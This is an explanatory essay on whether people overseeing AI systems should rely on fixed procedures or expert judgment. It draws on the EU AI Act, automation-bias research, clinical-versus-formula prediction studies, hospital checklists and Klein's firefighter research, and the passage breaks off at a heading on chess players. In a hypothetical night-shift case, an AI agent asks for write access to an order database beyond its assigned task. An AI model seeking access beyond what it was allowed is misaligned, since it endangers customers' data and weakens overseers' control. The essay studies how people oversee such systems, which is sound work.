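# When people overseeing AI should follow procedures and when they should use expert judgment

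## What overseeing an AI system involves

Overseeing an AI system means watching it while it runs and stepping in when its behavior creates a risk. The overseer is the person an organization assigns to this work, such as a radiologist checking an AI tool's reading of a scan, a hiring manager reviewing automated scores for job applicants, or an engineer in charge of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Overseers often have seconds or minutes to decide whether to let an action run, stop it or pass it to someone else. They can follow steps written in advance or rely on their own trained judgment. Nurses, fire commanders and soldiers faced the same choice long before AI agents existed, and much of the evidence on it comes from their work.

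### Monitoring and intervention

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when the risk calls for action according to "professional judgment, established criteria, or legal provisions". Oversight counts as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

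The "or" in that definition does not rank criteria against judgment when an overseer's criteria favor letting an action run but the same overseer's judgment favors stopping it. Gaube and colleagues' template for documenting oversight also leaves this open. In the entry on how overseers decide, an organization can fill in predefined rules or human judgment. That is reasonable in a framework meant to fit both hiring and insulin pumps, but it leaves the choice to whoever fills in the template.

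Monitoring means comparing what the system does with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Gaube and colleagues treat it as a problem of detecting signals, in which the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to act. Monitoring can fail because a cue is in a log that nobody has open or arrives too late, or because the overseer overlooks it on the screen or misreads it.

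Overseers can intervene by correcting a single output, halting the system, escalating the case or retraining the model. Some interventions follow from policies and guidelines set in advance, and overseers work out others on the spot. Either way, the overseer needs the authority and skill to act, and enough time left to carry out the action.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) say that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. For example, an overseer doesn't meet the first condition if the stop button doesn't work, or the third if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

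A written procedure can make up for some missing knowledge, because the overseer no longer has to work out the right action alone, but it cannot make up for a lack of power. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an example from 2020, when the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

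### Three jobs and their time pressure

Oversight covers three jobs done at different speeds, which Gaube and colleagues call real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. They illustrate each with air traffic control, where AI tools predict flight paths and suggest ways to avoid collisions.

- **Checking single outputs in real time.** The controller accepts, changes or overrides each suggestion as it appears. Monitoring is continuous, and nobody can park an aircraft in mid-air while they think.
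- **Watching the system over weeks.** Engineers and experienced controllers look for trends in error rates and incident reports, typically in weekly or monthly reviews. Their interventions include retraining a model or redesigning a tool.
- **Enforcing rules.** Compliance officers compare logs and incident reports with regulations and internal standards, largely through scheduled audits. They can demand evidence, require corrections or suspend a system.

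Only the first job is routinely done under time pressure. The other two can become urgent after a serious incident, when engineers may have to switch to a backup system immediately or compliance staff may have to cut off someone's access. The EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind because it is a person's last chance to act before the output takes effect.

In the air traffic example, the slower jobs tend to rely more on rules than the hurried one does. Regulations and set processes guide the engineers' decisions, and internal procedures fix the thresholds at which compliance officers step in. The controller, who has the least time, works largely by recognizing patterns and chooses from a range of options, including switching off an AI function and going back to manual procedures. This is the researchers' illustration, not a measurement of real control rooms, so it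 is weak evidence about what works. It does show that a short deadline alone is not enough reason to choose rules over judgment.

The controller in that example is a highly trained professional, which is typical. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that organizations typically give real-time oversight to experts in the subject or to people trained to spot AI failures, because monitoring and intervening require expert judgment. The work was still hard for experts in their own workshops, where specialists in computer science and psychology had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

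### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The best-known legal duty of human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It covers "high-risk" systems: safety components of regulated products, and systems used in sensitive fields such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* places the main duty on the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must deliver it in such a way that overseers can, as appropriate:

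- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Almost all of this depends on judgment. The article sets no threshold for overriding an output and no procedure for stopping a system. Its one fixed step applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

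Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, using it in place of one's own search for information. Experience does not remove it. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI tool. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both experienced and inexperienced radiologists. Anyone who argues for trusting experts has to account for this result, because experts overseeing an AI system nearly always see its output before they reach their own judgment.

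Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the provider of an AI system must make awareness of automation bias possible, but the bias arises in the workplace of the deployer, the organization that uses the system. The deployer's own duty, under Article 26, is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect enforcement to be hard, because proving that an overseer relied too heavily on a machine often requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

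Article 14 does not apply yet. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, delayed the rules on high-risk systems. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive fields and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

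The legislators gave late technical standards, which might include detailed procedures for overseers, as one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an update of October 2026, lists one finished standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a more basic problem, which is that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough. For now, the Act does not tell organizations when their overseers should follow a rule and when they should use their own judgment.

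### A request on the night shift

Companies that run online services keep engineers on call to deal with faults. In *Being an On-Call Engineer*, Spadaccini and Guliani (2015) draw on their work at Google and describe this duty as critical to keeping services reliable. Even without AI agents, on-call engineers can receive a lot of alerts. Google's *On-Call* includes a reader's question from a team whose engineer received about a hundred in a typical 24-hour shift, or roughly one every 14 minutes. The team ignored many of them, and the real problems were hard to find among the rest.

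In a hypothetical case, a night-shift engineer at an online shop supervises several AI agents that change the shop's live software. One agent is assigned to correct wrong delivery dates on the website and has permission to edit the code of the page that shows them. It sends the engineer a permission prompt (a request for approval before taking an action) to change records in the database that holds every customer's orders. Its stated reason is that the wrong dates come from that database.

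The agent is requesting wider access than the task seems to need, but the reason it gives could be true. The request expires after 90 seconds, and the agent will then abandon the repair half done. If the engineer approves and the agent is mistaken, the agent could damage thousands of orders before anyone notices. The other agents are still working, and any of them may send the engineer another request.

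### What a procedure would have the engineer do

A procedure is a set of steps, thresholds or rules, fixed in advance, for what to do under stated conditions. The engineer's employer could write one in several forms.

- **A checklist** is a list of points to confirm before acting. Does the request name a specific resource? Is that resource on the list for this task? Can someone undo the change? One "no" means refusal.
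- **A numerical threshold** ties an action to a measured value, for example "suspend any agent that asks for extra access three times in an hour".
- **A scripted response** fixes the order of steps once a condition holds: refuse the request, pause the agent, save its log, telephone the senior engineer.
- **A standing rule** is a decision made in advance to allow, refuse or ask about a whole class of AI actions. With the rule "no agent may change order records at night" built into the software, the request would fail automatically and the engineer might never see it.

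These forms leave the engineer with different amounts to do. A checklist still needs someone to read the request and decide whether "the order database" is specific enough. With an automatic standing rule, no one has to decide when the request arrives, because whoever wrote the rule already exercised that judgment, probably in the daytime and with colleagues to consult. A standing rule also cuts the number of prompts, which matters because people pay less attention to prompts after seeing many of them (approval fatigue).

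Suppose the employer has chosen the scripted response and applies it to any request outside an agent's assigned task. The engineer refuses the request, pauses the agent, saves the log and calls the senior engineer. This can all be done within 90 seconds, and someone in their first week could do it as well as a veteran. It keeps the orders safe, but if the agent was right about the cause, customers will keep seeing wrong delivery dates until the senior engineer has dealt with it.

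### What judgment would have the engineer do

Expert judgment is a decision made by someone with tested skill at the task, without a rule that determines the answer. Much of it rests on intuition, which in this field means recognizing a situation from patterns in memory without consciously comparing options. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied fire commanders, built his recognition-primed decision model around this kind of recognition.

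An engineer who has worked on this system for years might recognize the fault at once. Bad order records have caused wrong dates on the page before, so the agent's reason is plausible. But the agent has asked to change the records, and it only needs to read them to find the cause. The engineer refuses the request, gives the agent permission to read the records for ten minutes, and tells it to report what it finds. The script did not include this middle option. Another experienced engineer might look at the agent's last few actions, see that it has been opening files unrelated to delivery dates, and shut it down. Both would be using judgment, and a manager who reads the log in the morning may find it hard to tell whether either of them was right or just lucky.

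Procedures and expert judgment both run into trouble in a novel situation, meaning an event that whoever wrote the procedure did not foresee or that the overseer has had no chance to learn. An event may be novel in only one of these ways. The script may leave out a repair that needs a second database because no one foresaw it, while the engineer has seen a dozen. Or the script may cover a type of attack that the engineer has never met. The overseer also cannot count on the AI system to indicate which case applies. The EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot assess the limits of their own abilities, and that even one that registers high uncertainty may not hand control to a person.

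The veteran's experience also helps only if the veteran looks at the fault. With a fluent explanation on the screen and 90 seconds to decide, approving is easiest, and automation bias makes approval more likely. An engineer in the first month of the job has no past faults to compare this one with, so any decision they make in that time without a rule is a guess.

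## The case for fixed procedures

People who favor fixed procedures argue that experts apply their knowledge unevenly, even when they know far more than any script contains. The same engineer might refuse a request at ten in the evening and approve an identical one at four in the morning. Under stress, people skip steps they could recite in a quiet room, and they often feel sure of judgments that turn out to be wrong. A rule fixed in advance leads to the same decision whoever is on shift. It also gives a manager reading last night's log a standard to check the engineer's actions against, which the manager would lack if the engineer had simply used judgment.

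Most of the evidence for fixed procedures comes from outside AI. Since the 1920s, researchers have compared professionals' predictions with those of simple formulas. More recently, hospitals have tested checklists.

### Formulas against professionals

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic argument for fixed procedures in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared two ways of using the same information about a person to make a prediction, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. In the clinical method, a professional thinks the information over. In the statistical or mechanical method, someone applies a formula, table or other fixed rule to it. About 20 studies had compared the two methods by then. The statistical method did at least as well as the professionals in every one, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective,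 Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

The professionals often had more information than the formulas did. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counselors predicted the grades of first-year students. They had aptitude scores, school records, personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interviewer's notes, and they also interviewed each student. The formula used only one aptitude score and the high school record. Its predictions were as accurate as the counselors' for female students and more accurate for male students.

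A mechanical method can still use human impressions. Wittman's 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy had 30 items, many of them psychiatrists' opinions about the patient's personality. Wittman fixed only how the items were added up. Of the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale correctly predicted 90% and the hospital's psychiatrists 52%. A checklist for permission prompts could work the same way, with a person judging whether a request is specific enough and a rule determining what follows from the answers.

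Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) made a much larger count in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) of 136 studies on health and human behavior. Mechanical prediction was clearly more accurate in 63 studies, clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. "Clearly" here means a gap like 60% versus 50% of predictions correct. Grove and Meehl gave the counts as 64, 8 and 64 in an early summary.

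In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the formula's data and more, and the formula never had more data than the clinicians. The clinicians' experience made little or no difference to the result. Grove and Meehl looked for a common feature in the eight exceptions, hoping to identify a field in which clinicians do better, but found none.

Professionals rarely beat the formula in these studies, but they tied with it in almost half of them. Grove and Meehl count the ties in the formula's favor because formulas are cheaper. Meehl once estimated that reaching a decision in a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. An overseer with 90 seconds has a similar reason to prefer the rule when it does as well as judgment, if the rule is quicker to apply.

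Daniel Kahneman also read Meehl's book, as a young psychologist assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) recounts that he felt strongly after each interview that he knew the candidate and how they would perform in combat. Reports from the training school showed that these assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling was just as strong with the next candidate. Kahneman called this the illusion of validity. Confidence often depends on how well the pieces of information fit together, even when the information is poor. This is a particular problem for someone reading an AI agent's request, because a fluent explanation fits together whether or not it is true.

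### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

Inconsistency is one reason professionals with more information do no better than a formula. Goldberg (1970) found a way to measure its effect in *Man versus Model of Man*. He reanalyzed data that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic based on their scores on a personality questionnaire. All the patients already had diagnoses of either psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check the ratings against them.

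For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a linear equation that predicted the clinician's ratings from the questionnaire's 11 scores, without using the diagnoses. Each equation therefore copied one clinician's way of weighing the scores, with the day-to-day variation removed. He then compared the clinicians and their equations with the diagnoses, and 25 of the 29 equations were more accurate than the clinicians they came from. To test the equations on new cases, Goldberg built them from a tenth of the patients and applied them to the rest, and 72% were still more accurate than their clinicians.

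Goldberg's explanation was that clinicians get bored, tired, ill or distracted, and so rate identical profiles differently, while an equation always gives identical profiles the same rating. Kahneman and Klein, who come from research traditions with opposite attitudes to experts, both call this the only plausible explanation.

The size of the gain also matters. In the table, a correlation would be 1 for perfect agreement with the diagnoses and 0 for no relation.

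| Source of the judgment | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Simple formula using five of the scores | 0.44 |
| Most accurate equation copied from a clinician | 0.43 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Average rating of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Typical equation copied from a clinician | 0.31 |
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |

Replacing the typical clinician with an equation raised accuracy only from 0.28 to 0.31. Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians raised it more, because one person's bad day has little effect on an average. Goldberg could not improve on that average by turning it into an equation. Inconsistency is therefore an argument for second opinions as well as for rules. Goldberg objected that pooling was expensive because every clinician has to judge every case. Pooling may also be impossible on a night shift, when there may be nobody else to ask.

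### The lens model equation

Goldberg's result follows from an equation that researchers developed in the 1960s from the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In the lens model, a person judges something they cannot see directly, such as a disease, through a set of cues, such as test scores. One linear formula describes how the cues relate to the real outcome, and another describes how they relate to the person's judgment. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that links the two:

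accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Accuracy is the correlation between the person's judgments and the outcomes. The other terms are also correlations:

- **G, cue knowledge,** is the match between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high when the person gives each cue about the right weight.
- **Rₑ, predictability,** is how closely the best linear formula follows the outcomes. It belongs to the task, and no amount of skill changes it.
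- **Rₛ, consistency,** is how closely a linear formula follows the person's own judgments.
- **C, the residual term,** is the match between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It rises above zero if the person picks up something real that the formulas miss, such as an unrecorded cue or a telling combination of cues.

Suppose an overseer rates the risk of permission prompts by how much access the agent requests, whether someone could undo the change and what the agent did just before. The overseer's cue knowledge is 0.9, predictability is 0.7 and consistency is 0.7. Leaving out the residual term, accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.44. If the overseer applied the same policy with perfect consistency, accuracy would rise to 0.9 × 0.7 × 1, or 0.63, without the overseer learning anything new. Teaching the overseer to weigh the cues perfectly while consistency stayed at 0.7 would raise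 accuracy only to 0.49. On these numbers, writing down the overseer's policy and sticking to it improves accuracy far more than further training in what the cues mean.

An expert can outperform the formula through the residual term. A formula copied from the overseer's judgments leaves out that term, along with any insight it contains. In this example, the overseer would outperform the formula if C were above about 0.37.

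The studies found much lower values. The typical C in Goldberg's data was 0.08. Perfect consistency added about 0.07 to the typical clinician's accuracy, but losing the residual term took away a little under 0.05, which is why the net gain was so small. Karelaia and Hogarth averaged results from 259 tasks in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. The judges' mean accuracy was 0.55, and it would have been 0.64 for formulas copied from them. Mean C was only 0.05, though this average counts C as zero for the many experiments that did not report it.

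Their results favor experts in one respect. C averaged 0.03 when the experimenters gave people the cues, but 0.13 when people had to find or assess the cues themselves. An engineer who chooses which logs to open is closer to the second group, but 0.13 is still well short of what the overseer in the example would need.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, looked more closely at experts. "Bootstrapping" here means replacing a person with a formula copied from that person's judgments. Their main analysis used 35 studies of realistic tasks, such as doctors judging heart disease and loan officers predicting bankruptcy. The formulas were again more accurate on average, and there was no clear sign that experts gained less from them than novices did. But the results varied widely, and people beat their own formulas in some tasks, as clinicians did when estimating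 patients' IQ from inkblot tests. The average result is a reason to suspect that an untested expert is inconsistent, but an employer can't use it to determine whether a particular engineer is.

### Exceptions and the broken leg

One objection is that formulas miss unusual cases. Meehl illustrated this in 1954 with a now-famous example. A formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday, but the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone who knows about the cast should ignore the formula.

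Grove and Meehl accept this but doubt that it helps professionals much. A professional and a formula can differ in accuracy only when they disagree, so if professionals were usually right to override the formula, they would be more accurate overall. The studies show that they are not. Grove and Meehl think that people remember the times when an override would have prevented a mistake and forget the times when it would have caused one. A broken leg is also an unusually good reason to override, because anyone can verify it and everyone knows how it affects mobility, and neither is true of a parole board's sense that a certain prisoner is different.

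Grove and Meehl themselves point out a gap in the argument. Professionals also depart from a formula without meaning to, by being inconsistent or weighting the cues poorly. These accidental departures could hide the benefit of a smaller number of deliberate overrides that were mostly right. If so, telling professionals never to override would make them less accurate. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of departure. They provisionally advised keeping overrides but setting a high bar for them.

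This advice carries over to AI oversight fairly directly. If an engineer discovers that an agent is working on the wrong database, that is something like a broken leg, because a colleague could confirm it in the log. A feeling that the agent's explanation is probably fine doesn't qualify. Having a rule also makes it possible for an employer to record every override with its reason and outcome, and to learn after a few hundred cases whether its engineers' exceptions improve outcomes.

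### Checklists in hospitals

The formulas in these studies deal with weighing evidence. Checklists deal with forgetting, and hospitals have tested them on a large scale.

Patients in intensive care often need a central line, a tube into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. Pronovost and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, studied a program built on five well-known precautions:

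- washing hands;
- using full sterile barriers, such as gowns and drapes;
- cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine;
- avoiding the groin where possible;
- removing lines that the patient no longer needs.

The study covered 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months, and the mean rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

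Doctors already knew all five precautions, so the program is unlikely to have worked by teaching them something new. But besides using a checklist, units gathered the supplies in one cart, received regular reports on their own infection rates, and had staff stop any doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. The study had no control group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the checklist.

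Fixed procedures help because other people can check whether someone has followed them. A nurse with the power to stop a senior doctor may find it hard to say that the doctor's judgment is poor, but much easier to point out that the doctor has not put on a gown. Similarly, a junior engineer could point out that a senior colleague approved a request without confirming that someone could undo the change.

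*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports a test of a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. Surgical teams paused before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room to confirm such things as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the count of sponges and instruments. Between the 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced and the 3,955 treated after, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no control hospitals, and staff knew that researchers were watching.

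*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014), a much larger study, found no statistically significant change in deaths or complications. It used health records from 101 hospitals, covering more than 215,000 operations, to compare the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months afterwards. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. These results do not rule out a modest reduction in deaths, but they do rule out anything like the halving that Haynes and colleagues had reported.

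Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studied patient safety, argued in a commentary published with the Ontario study that many teams had probably not used the checklist properly, even though the hospitals reported very high compliance. If Leape was right, the study provides little evidence about checklists that teams do follow properly. But it also weakens the argument that procedures let others check the work, because the compliance records were misleading. An overseer who confirms "change is reversible" forty times a night may likewise soon do it without looking.

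*The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery* (Abbott et al., 2018) pooled 11 studies with about 450,000 patients. Checklist use was associated with 25% lower odds of death and 27% lower odds of complications. Results varied widely between studies, and most were not randomized, so hospitals or teams that used checklists may have been better in other ways. Surgical checklists probably help on average, but the benefit seems to depend heavily on how a hospital introduces them.

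### From prediction to action under time pressure

The prediction studies and these checklists don't closely match the work of an overseer with 90 seconds to decide. Goldberg's clinicians rated written profiles, and most of the people in Meehl's and Grove's studies faced no comparable deadline. The central-line and surgical checklists mostly apply to planned work, where a team can pause.

A formula also differs from a script. A formula estimates how likely something is, such as a relapse or a bankruptcy, while the script in the night-shift example tells an engineer what to do. A person could estimate the danger very well and still choose a bad response, or carry out a good one too slowly.

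Grove and Meehl answer a version of this objection from clinicians who say their job is to change what happens to patients, not to predict it. They reply that anyone who chooses an action, including doing nothing, relies on a prediction of its effects, so formulas that predict better should help people choose better. The reply is sound but incomplete. Refusing the agent's request makes sense only if the damage that granting it might do outweighs the harm of leaving the repair unfinished. But someone first has to estimate those risks, and the formulas in Meehl's tradition mostly drew on records of past cases whose outcomes were known.

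Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, explains why records of past cases matter. Suppose predictions are scored by their average success, and a person and a formula have the same data. For any group of cases that look alike in the data, the best possible prediction then depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group. A formula based on a good count of past cases is therefore very hard to beat while the future resembles the past. When that changes, the formula becomes less accurate, and Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason. A company that replaces its AI agents with a new model every few months may never record enough cases to get a good count for any of them.

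Procedures for overseers usually start as somebody's opinion about what could go wrong. Such procedures can still improve on expert judgment. Goldberg's equations contained only clinicians' opinions, yet they outperformed the clinicians. Grove and Meehl suggest that a clinic without outcome data could pool its experts' views into a formal rule, which they expect to do at least as well as the same experts deciding case by case. An employer could pool its senior engineers' views in the same way. However, the rule would contain the engineers' shared mistakes as well as their knowledge, and would repeat those mistakes every time it was applied.

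The most direct reply to the worry about time pressure comes from simulated emergencies. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams through 106 scenarios in a mock operating room, including cardiac arrest, severe bleeding and dangerous allergic reactions. Each team had crisis checklists for about half of its scenarios, chosen at random, and worked from memory in the rest. Teams missed 23% of the recognized life-saving steps when working from memory and 6% when they had the checklists. Every team did better with the checklists.

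This trial tested scripts that tell trained professionals what to do when they have very little time, and it compared each team's performance with and without them. It is therefore better evidence about AI oversight than the prediction studies, even though it is far smaller. It also counters the intuition that reading a list wastes time in an emergency. Of the participants, 97% said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient in such a crisis.

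The researchers measured missed steps in a simulator, not outcomes for real patients, and many of the steps they counted were listed on the checklists. The teams still had to recognize the kind of crisis before they could turn to the right page. The checklists covered every kind of emergency in the trial, so it did not test how the teams would have managed one that the checklists left out.

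## The case for expert judgment

The surgical teams still had to recognize for themselves what situation they were in. People who favor expert judgment argue that this is the hardest part of most urgent decisions and that rules help little with it. They think a fire commander who has sized up a fire correctly usually knows what to do next without comparing options or opening a manual.

Most of the research behind this view comes from naturalistic decision making, a school of psychology that studies experienced people doing their jobs. Gary Klein helped found it.

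### Naturalistic decision making

By the 1980s, experiments had shown that people rarely make decisions the textbook way, which is to list the options, rate each one on the same criteria and choose the one with the highest score. The experiments also showed that the mental shortcuts people use instead can lead to systematic errors. Klein (2008) argues that this research did not explain how people manage to make hard decisions with little time and poor information.

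The US Army began paying for field research on how experienced people make decisions in the mid-1980s. The Navy became interested after 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down. The researchers held their first conference in 1989. They studied nuclear plant operators, anesthesiologists, pilots, nurses and others, and built at least nine models of how they decide. Working separately, the researchers reached similar conclusions: experienced people quickly classify a situation as a familiar type and get an idea of what to do from that.

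The school defines a decision as committing to one course of action when plausible alternatives exist, even if the person never thinks of them. Without this broad definition, the researchers would have had little to study. Klein (2011), in *Insight*, recalls a practice interview with a firefighter who had been a commander for 12 years and could not remember ever making a decision. The commander said he just followed procedures, but when Klein asked to see the manuals, he replied that nothing was written down.

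### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein's model begins with a person recognizing a situation as typical. Suppose a commander arrives at a single-family house and sees smoke coming from the back. Experience suggests a kitchen fire, and this recognition brings four things with it:

- **cues** that deserve attention, such as the color and amount of smoke, and others that the commander can ignore;
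- **expectations** about what will happen next, for instance that the fire will die down soon after water reaches it;
- **goals** that make sense here, such as putting the fire out rather than only keeping it from spreading to other buildings;
- **a typical action**, which in this case is to send a crew inside with a hose.

One commander told Klein about a fire like this. Klein asked why the crew hadn't sprayed water through a back window, which would have kept them out of the burning building. The commander explained that this would push the fire further into the house. Spraying through the window could be the right choice if another house stood close by, but he had not considered it at the time.

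Expectations also help the person notice a mistake. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes an officer who led a crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was becoming very hot and very quiet. The officer didn't know what was happening but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but the researchers think he had noticed a mismatch between the heat, the sound and the effect of the water. In the model, a mismatch like this leads the person to look for more information and reassess the situation.

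If the situation still looks familiar, the person can use mental simulation, which means imagining how the typical action would play out in these circumstances. The person adopts the action if it works in imagination, changes it if it almost works, and otherwise drops it and tries the next most typical one.

One commander went through this process while rescuing a woman who had jumped from a highway overpass. She was lying semiconscious and face down on the metal supports of a sign, with two firefighters holding on to her. The commander considered the options one at a time:

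1. The standard rescue harness fastens at the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it and saw that this would endanger her and the crew. Attaching it from behind would strain her back.
2. A standard rescue strap had the same problems.
3. He could think of no other way to use the strap that was simple enough to explain to the crew.
4. A ladder belt, which firefighters wear to secure themselves to a ladder, can fasten from behind with one buckle. He ordered the crew to use it.

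All this took less than a minute, and he never compared two options side by side. The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of search "satisficing", which means taking the first option that is good enough. It suits firefighting because fires grow so fast that a good action now is often better than the best action later.

The recognition-primed decision model combines intuition with analysis. Gary Klein warns that recognition alone would be too risky because it sometimes suggests a flawed action, while analysis alone would take so long that a fire would be out of control. The model's "most critical assertion", according to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* on Klein's website, is that experience lets people come up with a plausible option first.

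### The fireground study

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco developed the model from interviews with fire officers and first published the results in 1986. Seven of the ten fire departments they contacted took part. Some departments let the researchers approach any officer, and others picked the officers themselves. The 26 officers had an average of 23 years' experience, and none had less than 12.

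The researchers asked about 32 incidents that had been nonroutine or had challenged the officer in command. Nearly all were fires. In interviews of about two hours, each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then built a timeline and asked what the officer had known, noticed and considered at each point.

The interviewers identified 156 decision points, moments when an officer could have taken at least two courses of action. Officers usually couldn't name an alternative, so the interviewers asked what a foolish beginner might have done or suggested an alternative themselves.

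| How the officer reached the decision | Decision points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the situation and acted on it | 127 | 81% |
| Compared two or more options | 18 | 12% |
| Worked out a new option for an unfamiliar situation | 11 | 7% |

Eight of the 18 comparisons came from one oil pumping station fire, which was outside the local commanders' experience. Officers made 78% of all the decisions in under a minute, by their own estimates. Even when they compared options, they usually chose based on one or two factors, such as safety or speed.

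Klein reports that the share of recognition-based decisions in his studies generally ranged from 80% to 90%, and that other researchers have replicated this.

### Weaknesses in the interview evidence

The interviews depended on memory, and 13 of the 32 incidents had happened more than a year earlier. A commander who weighed two options for three seconds might not remember doing so. Klein and colleagues reply that they asked about comparisons first, and looked for other explanations only when the officer could not describe any. They asked what officers had seen, heard and thought at a given moment, which people can report more reliably than their reasons. They had also expected commanders to compare just two options, a hypothesis they had considered radical but that turned out to be too conservative.

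These replies make it unlikely that the officers were simply telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear. Klein and colleagues accept that the officers' recall may still be inaccurate, and they offer the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

The researchers' classification of decisions is a bigger problem for anyone choosing between procedures and judgment. They had a category for following a procedural rule of the form "if X, then do Y", but they put none of the 156 decisions in it. This was partly because they had trouble telling rule-following from recognition, since in both cases a person matches a situation to an action. They found no rule that a complete novice could have applied safely, but in many of the 127 recognized situations an officer may have been applying a standard procedure learned long ago. The study is therefore good evidence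 that commanders rarely compare options, but much weaker evidence that they work without procedures.

It also did not measure how good the decisions were, because the researchers were interested in how officers made them. They did find errors of judgment in some incidents. The overpass rescue nearly failed because ladder belts are made to fit firefighters in heavy coats. The woman slipped through hers and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. When the commander mentally simulated the rescue, he had noticed the problems with the harness but not the one with the belt. He realized afterwards that a rope around her wrists would have been better.

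The researchers also did not test the officers' skill, relying instead on rank, length of service and sometimes the department's choice. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, admit that years of experience and rank do not always track performance well. The studies in Meehl's tradition did compare professionals' judgments with outcomes, and those professionals often had long experience too. The fireground study describes how experienced people decide, so it doesn't contradict Meehl's findings. Commanders could decide by recognition and still be wrong fairly often.

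Another objection is that nonroutine incidents may not be typical of the job. Klein and colleagues answer that difficult incidents should involve more deliberation than ordinary ones, so their figure for recognition is, if anything, too low. They add that many decisions within these incidents were routine. This is a good defense of the percentages, but it doesn't address the quality of the decisions, because officers mostly described incidents they had not chosen for a disappointing outcome.

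### Tests with chess players

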